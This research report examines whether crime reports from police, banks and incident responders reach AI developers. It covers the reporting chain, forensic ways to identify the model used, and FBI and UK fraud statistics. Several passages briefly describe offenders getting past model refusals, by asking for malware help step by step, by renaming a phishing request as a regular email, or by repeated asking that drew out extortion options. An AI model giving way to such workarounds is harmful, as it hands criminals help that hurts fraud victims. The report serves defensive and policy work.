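# Whether reports of AI-enabled crime from police and incident responders reach model developers

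## What counts as a signal, and the steps between a crime and a safeguard

AI-enabled crime is crime in which the offender used an artificial intelligence system as a tool. Lawal and Jones's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes a Hong Kong fraud in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses) of the company's senior executives. Other offenders clone a voice and phone a family, pretending to be a relative in distress. AARP, the American organisation for older people, lists this scheme among AI-related scams. A model may also help with the code for a computer intrusion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* mentions Russian-language operators who wanted malware and asked ChatGPT for coding help one step at a time after it blocked their direct requests.

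Victims usually see these crimes first. Some call their bank, where a fraud team tries to stop or trace the payment. Some go to the police, or in the United States to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which receives a few thousand complaints a day. A company with intruders in its network may call a computer emergency response team (CERT), the national or sector body that handles cyber incidents, or hire a security firm to investigate. This report calls both CERTs and security firms incident responders. Nearly all of the people victims turn to get involved after the harm has occurred.

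The developer, the company that trains the model and offers it as a service or publishes it, can see what users type into its own service but rarely sees the victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company found running a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Its investigators could read the scammers' daily reports, which gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum to aim for in the final extraction. But OpenAI could not verify what anyone had lost, because its main evidence was the scammers' own inputs. Banks and police hold the evidence it lacked, including payment records and the victims' phones. It matters, then, whether what they learn reaches the developer and whether anything changes when it does.

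### Three kinds of signal

Here, a signal is information about AI-enabled crime that a developer could act on. The kind of information determines what the developer can do.

An account-level signal identifies a user or a conversation, such as an email address, a phone number, a payment card, or a piece of generated text with the time it was sent. The developer can use it to search its records, ban the account and look for connected accounts. Such signals quickly become less useful because an offender can open a new account.

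Method-level signals describe how offenders misuse a model, and they stay useful after an offender changes accounts. The developer can use them to retrain a filter, teach the model to refuse a certain pattern of requests, or watch for that pattern. Romance fraud shows why outside help might matter here. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of the scam trade and five victims, as well as a test in which popular safety filters detected 0.0% of romance-baiting dialogues. This result is not so surprising, because most messages in a romance scam look like romance. A detective who has read three months of one victim's chat knows the order in which affection, secrecy and money come up, which a filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect.

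Police knowledge of criminal methods sometimes informs safety work. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), researchers wrote prompts for each stage of a crime, asked law enforcement partners and policy officials to check the scenarios, and ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen models. But police checking test scenarios is different from police reporting a particular crime to a particular company.

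Trend-level signals are counts showing that a kind of misuse is growing. For example, PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that "contained references to" AI. A developer can't ban an account based on a count, but can use one to shift priorities, for instance by moving investigators to romance fraud or testing the next model for voice impersonation before release.

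### The seven steps

A safeguard is anything a developer does to prevent or stop misuse, from training a model to refuse to checking identities and banning accounts. For a crime to lead to a change in a safeguard by way of the people who investigated it, and for those people to learn of the change, seven things have to happen:

1. Someone notices that the offender used AI.
2. Someone identifies the model.
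3. Someone records this where others can find it.
4. Whoever holds the record passes it on.
5. The right team at the developer receives it.
6. The developer acts.
7. The developer tells the reporter the result.

A trend-level signal can skip step 2. For example, a count of frauds involving generated photographs is useful even if nobody knows which model made the photographs. An account-level signal needs step 2 because only one company holds the account.

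An invented case illustrates the losses. Carol is a retired school secretary in Ohio. A man calling himself Daniel and claiming to be an engineer on an oil platform wrote to her on a dating site. Over eleven weeks he sent her photographs and voice messages, and she sent him $38,000 in four bank transfers. "Daniel" was a worker in a scam compound. He made the photographs with one company's image generator and the voice with a second company's cloning tool, and he used a third company's chatbot to put his messages into good English.

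Carol's bank questions the fourth transfer, and its fraud team looks at where the money went but has no particular reason to study the photographs. Carol insists that Daniel is real because she has heard him speak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the FBI's annual report, which describes synthetic content as "increasingly difficult to detect". Eventually Carol's niece notices that a scar on Daniel's chin changes sides between pictures. Nobody suspects that AI produced the voice or the messages, so the process stops at step 1 for two of the three developers.

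The niece suspects AI but doesn't name a model. The picture files carry no label, and the scar shows only that some generator made them. Even a good guess about one tool would leave any others unidentified, and using several tools together seems to be getting more common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly banning people who appeared to use several AI models for one purpose. After step 2, the only description left of the case is "AI photographs, source unknown".

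Carol then files a complaint, and the local police open a file under romance fraud. Whether AI appears in either depends on whether she mentions the scar and whether the officer types it in. If she mentions it, her complaint can add one to a national count, which is a trend-level signal. The photographs and the order of the messages, which a developer could use to improve a filter, stay on her phone. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) proposed a taskforce inside the National Crime Agency to collate data from all UK police forces and log how criminal groups use AI. The proposal suggests that no one was keeping such a log properly at the time.

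At step 4 the detective has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the police, and there is no obvious person to tell. Other industries have information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies through which organisations exchange threat information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends creating one for frontier AI. Without a body like this, the detective would have to write to each developer herself, and in this case she knows of none. Most cases like Carol's would probably end here, in an accurate file that no developer reads.

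Suppose she correctly guesses which company made the image generator and looks for somewhere to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out where to send a report. Developers often have two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report. The survey covered four forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and three of them accept only vulnerabilities. Carol's photographs don't qualify, because the generator worked as designed. Developers also said they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and the location to fix a problem, but most forms collect only the model's name. These channels are for researchers and the public, and police may have better ones, so the survey is indirect evidence about a detective's chances. Still,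 her email could easily go to a security team that closes it as out of scope.

If the email does reach the people who investigate misuse, they need something to search for. With the original image and a date, the company may be able to find the account that made the image, provided it has kept the records. But months have passed, and Daniel's operator may have moved on. The method could stay useful to the company for longer, if anyone has written it down. Step 6 can go much further with a good lead, meaning the information that starts a developer's investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a romance and investment scam network in Cambodia. Acting on a lead from WhatsApp, another technology company, OpenAI banned the network's accounts, passed indicators to industry partners and authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

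The detective, meanwhile, hears nothing back, so she doesn't know whether she picked the right company or which details would have helped, and she may not bother next time. Companies do sometimes give each other feedback. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes how OpenAI shared its findings on a romance-baiting network with industry peers, and Meta then investigated and reported back on where the activity seemed to originate.

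Modest losses add up over a chain this long. As a hypothetical example, if half the remaining cases were lost at each of the first six steps, fewer than two in a hundred would end with a developer acting. The effect of these losses depends on the type of signal. Scammers reuse their methods, so one well-described case out of a hundred might be enough to improve a filter. For account-level signals, however, each lost case can leave an offender's account open.

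### Referrals go from developers to police

Most of the publicity about AI companies and the police concerns referrals, which are reports that a developer sends to police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) studies "proactive referral", in which the company reports a private conversation to the authorities without being asked. It begins with two cases. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office, after Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

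OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in one quarter, a number that Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* came without a baseline. That number has no bearing on whether police knowledge reaches developers. Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. The process starts on the developer's service and ends with prosecutors and courts, and none of these stages brings information back to the company.

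The subject matter also differs. OpenAI's published policy is to refer cases that pose an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, by which it means planned violence. Carol's scammer would not clearly meet that test, although OpenAI shared indicators with authorities in the Cambodian case.

Police also ask developers for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data in the first half of 2026, plus 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. A company that receives a request naming an account learns that investigators are interested in it, so the request may incidentally serve as a signal about that account. But the requests are meant to obtain evidence, and the totals don't show whether any safeguard changed afterwards.

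### Open-weight models break the last steps

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The developer cannot see or ban people who run the model on their own machines.

Suppose Daniel's photographs came from such a model on a computer in the compound. The first four steps are no harder than before, and a forensic examiner might even identify the exact model. The detective can still write to the developer, but the developer has no log to search or account to close, and the person running the model can remove any filter that came with it. A description of the method might help the developer improve the next release, and a rising count might lead the developer not to publish the next set of weights, but neither affects the copies already in use. If the offender rents the model from a hosting company, that company can ban him, so the report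 should go to the host.

Evidence of this kind of use already exists. Participants in the workshop that Lawal and Jones summarise noted that offenders quickly began using openly released models, such as early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, to make abuse imagery. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* found that "uncensored" models scored higher for actionable criminal help, though models gave limited help of this kind overall. Britain's AI Security Institute notes that companies are compressing models, some of them open, to run on smartphones, and expects criminal use to grow as a result.

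Openly available models also limit how much success at step 6 helps. A ban or a better filter on a commercial service may stop the crime, or the offender may switch to a model that nobody monitors.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Forensic work on seized phones, servers and files provides evidence about steps 1 and 2. It can establish that an offender used AI and sometimes which model, but not whether anyone told the developer. Crime statistics provide evidence about step 3, but a low count could mean either that offenders seldom use AI or that victims and officers seldom notice it or write it down.

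For step 4, the useful documents are the mandates and membership lists of information-sharing bodies and the laws on what police and banks may disclose. These show who could pass a signal to whom, but a developer's name on a membership list is not evidence that anyone sent it anything.

Threat reports, in which developers publish accounts of misuse they found and stopped, are the main source on steps 5 and 6. If a developer credits the police with a lead, that is strong evidence that the chain worked at least once. The lack of a credit is much weaker evidence that police supplied no lead, since developers choose which cases to publish and police may prefer not to be mentioned. Routine records rarely cover step 7, so the best source on it is the people who sent the reports.

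Only a case traced from the victim to the developer's response can show all seven steps together. Such cases are likely to over-represent success, because a signal that never got beyond a police file leaves little to trace. Older reporting systems, such as those for child abuse imagery and software flaws, can show which steps other fields have made routine and what that required.

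## Forensic traces: how investigators learn which AI model was used

The worker who played Daniel copied his English messages out of a chatbot and pasted them into a dating site. The messages on Carol's phone are plain text, with nothing attached to show where they came from. His computer in the scam compound may still have them in a chat history, along with the prompts that produced them and an account name. An investigator's findings depend mostly on which of the two devices she can search. She may learn only that the offender used AI, or she may also learn which product or whose account he used.

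### Chat histories and logs on the offender's machine

A seized computer is usually the best source of evidence about which AI model was used. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues simulated a suspect's activity on one Windows 11 machine. They asked ChatGPT for a phishing email, which it refused to write until they called it a regular email, and had it alter a credit card image and an employee record. They then deleted the app and searched for remaining traces with five common forensic tools.

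The computer's memory still held text from the phishing email unless someone had restarted the machine. The Windows registry, a database of settings, showed that the app had been on the computer even after a shutdown. A network capture showed contact with ChatGPT's servers, but it has to be running at the time, and it gives investigators addresses rather than conversations. ChatGPT's export function gave prompts, timestamps and user information, but using it requires access to the account. The study gives examples but doesn't report how often these traces can be recovered, and it didn't test encrypted drives, which a careful offender is likely to have.

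Tools that write and run code on the user's own machine tend to leave more traces. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, draws on prompt logs from machines running such tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, so Talos didn't have to seize anything.

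The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a similar find, an attacker's open server with more than 13,000 files. The attacker had used Claude Code to understand and repair a scanning program, and a file of "confirmed hits" indicated that the program had broken into more than 900 companies. The server also held transcripts of the work with Claude Code and a setting that named a specific model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

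Logs like these can also show how an offender got around a safeguard. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes recovered sessions in which most of both models' policy blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. The attacker eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling the data. A developer could learn a lot from that exchange, even if the account has long been inactive.

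Offenders can delete logs, encrypt drives or wipe rented servers. Police also need access to the machine, which a detective in Ohio usually can't get if it is in a Cambodian compound.

### Records from the developer

If the police have a suspect and know which product the suspect used, they can ask its developer for the user's records. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* describes non-content requests, such as subpoenas, for a user's name, email address and payment information, and content requests, such as search warrants, for the text and files in the user's inputs and outputs. Such requests normally start with a known person. For example, Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, mentions an FBI warrant to xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its chatbot, Grok.

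Investigators used a warrant, which became public in October 2025, to try to identify a suspect from ChatGPT prompts. According to Stanford CIS (2025), the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites mentioned using ChatGPT to an undercover agent and described specific prompts and replies. The government then asked OpenAI for the account used to enter those prompts.

The same kind of search might work on a scam message, if the detective guessed the right developer and the scammer hadn't edited the text. Pfefferkorn also points out that OpenAI's exact search capabilities aren't public, and that its policy requires legal demands to "unambiguously identify" the account. A tip might avoid the identification requirement, since the company could search its own records without handing anything over.

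A developer may learn little about misuse even from a successful warrant. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that the prompts in the child abuse case seemed to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes. The records could help identify a suspect, but OpenAI could not learn from those prompts what criminal method to block.

Developers don't keep records forever either. For part of 2025, a court order required OpenAI to indefinitely keep content from consumer ChatGPT and from its API, which lets other software use its models. That duty ended on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that it never keeps these customers' prompts or the answers, so investigators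 with a warrant could not get those conversations from OpenAI.

### Keys, prompts and network logs

Some malware calls a model while it runs, for instance to write its next command. To do this, it needs a prompt and usually an API key, the secret string that identifies a customer to the model's provider. If the attacker put both in the malware file, an analyst can often read them there. The prompt shows what the attacker wanted from the model, and the key belongs to one account with one provider.

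*LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes how their team at the security company SentinelOne searched for such files. The team wrote rules to match the format of each provider's keys and ran a year-long search on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of these were leaks with no malicious purpose, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key in an uploaded file is weak evidence of crime. The team also searched for prompts and used a model to judge which ones looked malicious, which led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind.

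An API key found in malware may lead investigators to a hosting company rather than the model's developer. The LAMEHUG malware, for example, used Alibaba's Qwen model through Hugging Face. Other malware, such as PromptLock, runs an open-weight model locally and needs no outside account.

A victim's network logs might show a machine contacting a model provider for no legitimate reason. That suggests which provider the attacker used, but only the provider can connect the traffic to an account. The traffic may also not involve a model at all. Akamai found malware that disguised its control traffic as requests to a language model. The logs may also be gone by the time anyone looks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes investigations by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, warns that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, while intruders using one kind of malware stayed for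 nearly 400 days.

### Labels and watermarks

Images, audio and video can carry marks that plain text can't. Some generators attach provenance metadata, a signed record in the file of which tool made it. C2PA, an industry standard, defines a format for these records. An intact record with a valid signature is good evidence of which product was used, though it doesn't normally identify the user. But a screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many messaging and social media services remove it when they process images. Daniel's photographs could easily have lost their records before they reached Carol.

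A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound itself. Watermarks can survive some cropping and compression, but heavy editing may destroy them. The investigator also needs a detector for the right company's watermark, so a negative result rules out very little. With an open-weight generator, the user can often remove the step that adds the watermark.

Cloned voices on the telephone are even harder to trace. Most people who get a panicked call from a "grandson" don't record it, so investigators have no recording to examine. Even if they do, the phone line has compressed the sound, which can damage both a watermark and the small irregularities that detectors rely on.

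### Judging by style

Without a log, a key or a label, the investigator has to judge from the content. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a fairly successful example. During a ransomware investigation in early 2026, IBM's analysts found a script that had kept a server open to the attackers for more than a week. It had long comments, careful error handling, clearly named variables and an unused function. The comments also wrongly described the script as "polymorphic", meaning able to rewrite itself.

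IBM's analysts concluded that a language model had probably written the script. They couldn't determine which one, though the script's quality suggested a less advanced model. They expect it to be much harder to tell whether a model wrote compiled malware, because compilation removes comments and usually most of the names. IBM gives no error rate for these judgments, and one would be hard to measure on real cases because only the gang knows how it wrote the script.

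Scam messages offer even less evidence of which model wrote them. They are short, several models write similar English, and users can ask for a different style. OpenAI found that scammers, probably in Cambodia, had asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, the long dashes that many people take as a sign of AI writing. An honest person may also use a chatbot to translate a message, so AI wording isn't evidence of fraud.

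Statistical detectors estimate how likely it is that a model produced a text, image or recording. When most of the material is human, even a detector with a low error rate can produce a large share of false flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written messages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. A fraud team runs it on 10,000 messages, of which a model wrote 500. It correctly flags 450 of those and wrongly flags 190 human messages, so about 30% of the flags are mistakes. Accuracy may well be lower than in laboratory tests when the offender has edited the text or a phone has compressed the recording. Even a correct flag of this kind doesn't identify the developer the team should contact.

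### When the trace leads to the wrong company or person

Offenders who combine tools are harder to trace. OpenAI's October 2025 report gives an example from political propaganda rather than crime. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to write video scripts and then prompts for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but couldn't confirm which service made the videos. A detective with only the finished video has less evidence than OpenAI had, and little chance of identifying the service.

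Investigators can also misidentify the model if they rely on a product's name. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) examined logs from a campaign against government and financial systems. Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning. An investigator who saw only the words "Claude Code" might write to Anthropic, which may have received few or none of the prompts.

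The same difficulty arises with wrapper products, which put their own interface on another company's model. A victim or an officer sees the wrapper's name, and the developer may see only the wrapper company as its customer. Finding the offender then also requires the wrapper company's records. When an offender buys access from a reseller, the account details may be the reseller's.

Stolen access can lead investigators to an innocent person. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026), the attacker who breached the 14 companies was using a copy of Claude that came from a programmer who had used it to design websites. Someone broke into the programmer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied the whole server to a machine that the attacker controlled. The session logs included months of the programmer's harmless work,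 and any account details in that copy could have pointed to the programmer.

Criminals may fairly often use AI through stolen accounts. In the DFIR Report case, keys for AI services were the largest category of stolen credentials. Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* describes a growing trade in "token jacking", in which attackers run up charges on other people's AI accounts. A developer that learns of a stolen key can revoke it, but the account is in a victim's name. Kutscher mentions malware that looks for AI tools already on the victim's machine and runs its own prompts through them.

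### What responders found when they looked

Incident responders see many intrusions, but mostly from the victim's side. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 cases that its Unit 42 team handled in 2025. It concludes that attackers had moved to routine use of AI, but acknowledges that much of this use happens on attackers' own systems, "beyond our ability to directly observe". In one ransomware case, the evidence of AI use was unusually thorough comments and templated scripts. In an extortion case, it was the steady tone and timing of the replies, which the team thought could have come from either AI or ordinary templates. These are reasonable grounds for suspecting AI use, but I wouldn't expect a developer to find an account from them.

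Palo Alto had firmer evidence in a case where an employee used their employer's AI assistant against it. Forensic analysis showed the employee using the assistant to research internal systems, generate an attack script and fix errors in the script.

Mandiant's summary draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. In it, Kutscher declines to call 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI" and blames most of them on ordinary human and system failures. This is a judgment about what caused the breaches, and it would still hold even if attackers had used AI for translation or debugging in a large share of them.

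The studies of exposed logs provide much better evidence about each offender, but they include only careless ones. Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't publish. That may be partly because many of the logs came from tools that closed-model companies sell. Hackers who run open-weight models on their own machines could be missing from the study.

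Developers can count accounts directly. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and Verizon used some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. The information went from a developer to intrusion investigators, presumably because the investigators couldn't get it from victims' networks.

### Which crimes lead to an account

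Computer intrusions offer the best chance of identifying the AI account used, but usually only when the attacker exposes a server or leaves an API key in the malware. Misuse of an employer's AI assistant is easier to trace because the employer can check its own records. Police who seize an unlocked phone or laptop can also find an account, whatever the crime. By then they have often caught the suspect too, so banning the account may prevent little, and the prompts are probably more useful to the developer than the account name.

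Most fraud leaves much less evidence of which model was used. Investigators can identify the product that generated a photograph if its label or watermark survives. A cloned voice on an unrecorded call, a romance scam in plain text or a well-written extortion email normally gives them only a reason to suspect that AI was involved. The same is true of malware when the only sign is that its code looks machine-written.

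Ordinary contact details can sometimes make up for this. When OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts, it found that the email address behind at least one of them had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The address linked the account to the phishing, so nobody had to prove from the wording that a model had written the messages. Carol's detective has Daniel's email address and phone number, and she could send both to several developers without first working out which model he used.

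## Crime statistics and practitioner studies: what gets recorded

Carol's complaint can add to a national count of AI-enabled crime even if nobody identifies the models "Daniel" used, but only if somebody records that the offender used AI. The FBI and the City of London Police both published such counts in 2026.

### The FBI's first count

IC3, the FBI's complaint center, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The report's AI section is the first in its nearly 25-year history, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

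The average loss in an AI-labelled complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-labelled losses. But Americans reported losing about $8.6 billion to investment fraud altogether, so only 7.3% of those losses carried the AI label. The shares below come from dividing the FBI's AI figures by its totals for each type of crime.

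| Crime type | AI-labelled complaints | Share of complaints of this type | AI-labelled losses | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
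| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |

The shares seem to depend partly on what victims can see. An investment fraud victim may have watched a fake video of a celebrity. A victim of business email compromise, in which an offender poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, has an ordinary-looking email. A ransomware victim has locked files and a demand for money. Palo Alto Networks concluded from its own cases that attackers had moved to using AI routinely, so I am wary of treating the 0.4% for ransomware as a measure of how often ransomware gangs use AI.

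The FBI's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its rows add up to about 13,500 AI-labelled complaints, leaving out nearly 8,900. The FBI states that each complaint has only one crime type and that the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected that type, so the rows should add up to the total. The rows for all complaints also fall short, but by 24% rather than 40%. The missing AI complaints involve only about $95 million, so the dollar figures are more complete than the counts.

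### How a complaint gets the label

The FBI defines "AI Related" as "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." The complainant doesn't have to show, or even believe, that the offender used AI.

None of the headings or instructions on IC3's complaint form mention AI, let alone a particular AI product. Carol could enter the date, amount and destination of each of her four transfers. If she had paid with gift cards or through a cryptocurrency kiosk, she could also have named the card brand or the kiosk operator. But she would have to put her niece's discovery about the scar in a description of at most 3,500 characters, or in one of the boxes for other information.

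She may leave it out because of official advice. *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide to the form from the US Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime, tells victims that the most important details are the transactions and the scammer's contact information, and advises against writing at length about the scam "narrative". Victims also can't upload files, so Carol's photographs and voice messages would stay on her phone. The advice is sensible for recovering money, because an IC3 team needs account numbers quickly to try to freeze stolen funds. But it makes the reports less useful for learning about AI, since most people would mention AI in the narrative.

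The count therefore misses victims who don't notice the AI or don't mention it. The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud, arguing that the difference between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the difference doesn't show it, because some of those frauds presumably involved no AI and we can't tell from the complaints how many.

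The AI label can also be applied to crimes in which the offender didn't use AI. Suppose a man puts his savings into an "AI trading bot" that doesn't exist. His complaint mentions AI, but the offender may have used only a website and a telephone. Another victim might mention that she asked ChatGPT whether an investment site was genuine, and a third might wrongly believe that a caller had cloned her grandson's voice. Investment fraud seems especially prone to this error, since scammers tend to sell whatever investors are excited about.

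Both errors affect the total. Let *p* be the share of labelled complaints in which the offender used AI, and *s* the share of AI-enabled cases reported to IC3 that get the label. The true number of AI-enabled cases among the complaints is 22,364 × *p* ÷ *s*. To take invented values, if *p* is 70% and *s* is 50%, the total is about 31,300, or 3.1% of all complaints. If *s* is only 10%, it is about 156,500, or 15.5%. The FBI doesn't publish an estimate of either share. IC3 could estimate *p* fairly easily by having analysts re-read a few hundred labelled complaints and call some of the victims. Estimating *s* would be much harder, because many victims have no way of knowing whether the offender used AI.

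This means that $893 million is often called a minimum a little too confidently. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". The real losses probably are higher, since so many frauds go unreported or unrecognised, but the figure would be a true minimum only if offenders used AI in all the crimes behind the labelled losses.

### What else is in the complaints

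The FBI's count gives developers some help in setting priorities. The size of the investment losses is a reason to look more closely at fake endorsements and at accounts that write sales pitches for trading platforms. The FBI also describes how scammers use AI in each kind of fraud, for example to generate thousands of different conversations for prospective investors. But the tables don't separate voice cloning from video or text, so a company that makes only voice tools can't tell how much of the $893 million involved voice cloning.

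The FBI does publish the names of ransomware variants. Its annual report lists the ten that appeared most often in complaints, with Akira and Qilin at the top, and mentions 63 new variants identified during the year. Ransomware gangs often give their name in the ransom note, so the victim can copy it into a complaint. An offender who uses a chatbot has no reason to tell the victim which one. If the complaint form asked for the AI product, many victims would therefore leave the answer blank and some would guess wrong, although a few might report a visible watermark or company logo.

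The complaints may be more useful to developers for the contact details they contain. The form has space for the scammer's phone number and other contact information, which the Office for Victims of Crime wants victims to focus on. An email address reportedly linked one of OpenAI's banned Chinese-language accounts to phishing, and IC3 probably holds many scammers' email addresses, in complaints with and without the AI label.

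The FBI already publishes identifiers in other areas. In April 2025 it issued a list of internet domains associated with users of LabHost, a service for running phishing sites, and in May it published domains tied to cryptocurrency investment scams. Of the 30 industry alerts that the FBI lists for 2025, two have AI in the title. One is about data security for AI and the other is about using AI safely in industrial systems. Neither title concerns criminals' misuse of models. The FBI has also warned the public about criminals who use generative AI for financial fraud, but that warning doesn't identify any accounts that a developer could ban.

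### Where the $6.3 billion estimate comes from

*The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the Consumer Federation of America, puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The federation got this figure, which began to circulate in July 2026, by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1.

The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported the crime to law enforcement. The argument is that if one victim in seven reports, true losses are about seven times reported losses. The federation calls this conservative, because some studies have found reporting rates of 4% or 5%, which would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25.

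The result could be too high or too low. People who lose their life savings are probably more likely to report than people who lose $50. If so, unreported losses are smaller on average and the multiplier overstates the total. But the 14% covers reports to law enforcement generally, and IC3 receives only some of those, which would make the result too low. The survey is also from several years before chatbots and cheap voice cloning became widely available, so it can't show whether victims of AI-enabled fraud report at the same rate as other victims.

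More importantly for developers, the calculation adds no new information about AI, because the federation multiplied all the losses in the FBI report by the same 7.1. The total rose from $20.877 billion to $148.2 billion, but the AI share stayed at 4.3%. The multiplier also doesn't correct for victims who filed a complaint but didn't mention AI, which may be the larger problem.

The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also wrongly describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added" $6.3 billion to the national total. The $148.2 billion already includes that $6.3 billion, because the FBI applies its AI label in addition to a crime type, not as a separate category. If Carol mentions the scar, IC3 can file her $38,000 loss under romance fraud and also give it the AI label, but she has still lost $38,000 only once.

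### Counts in Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain's count is far smaller. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, published the first Report Fraud Annual Assessment in 2026, covering reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In the financial year 2025–26, victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports, up from 193 the year before, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

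The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* puts total reported fraud losses for the same year at £3.2 billion. AI-enabled fraud therefore made up about 0.3% of the losses, compared with 4.3% in the American figures. Offenders are unlikely to use AI fourteen times as much against Americans. The difference in definition probably explains a good part of the gap, because a victim who "identified AI as a factor" has made a stronger claim than one whose complaint merely refers to it. The two services also receive different mixes of crime. A developer that compared the two countries' figures could easily misjudge where misuse was worst.

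The fivefold rise in British reports is also hard to interpret. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud, a widely criticised service, and formally launched in January 2026, near the end of the financial year. According to The Record, the police attributed much of a similar jump in losses from hacked accounts to changes in reporting. In that category, 92% of the reports with a financial loss came in the second half of the year, as the new system arrived. The same change could have raised the number of reports mentioning AI. Victims have also read much more about deepfakes than they had two years ago, so more of them may think to mention one. AI-enabled crime may well have increased too, but the reports alone can't show by how much.

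The City of London Police's announcement of the assessment describes methods in broad terms. Investment fraud produced the most reports of AI-enabled crime, commonly involving generated videos of public figures who seemed to endorse an investment. Some victims believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking security checks. A developer of voice tools could use the voice-cloning reports at least as a reason to ask the banks for details. The announcement doesn't name any AI products or explain whether victims reported the use of AI by ticking a box or in their own words.

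The new service now handles reports faster, which could help with signals that go out of date. Between January and June 2026, the average time to review a report, decide whether to send it to a police force and update the victim fell from 37 days to five. The force says that victims' reports help law enforcement, government and "industry partners", but doesn't say in its announcement whether these partners include AI developers.

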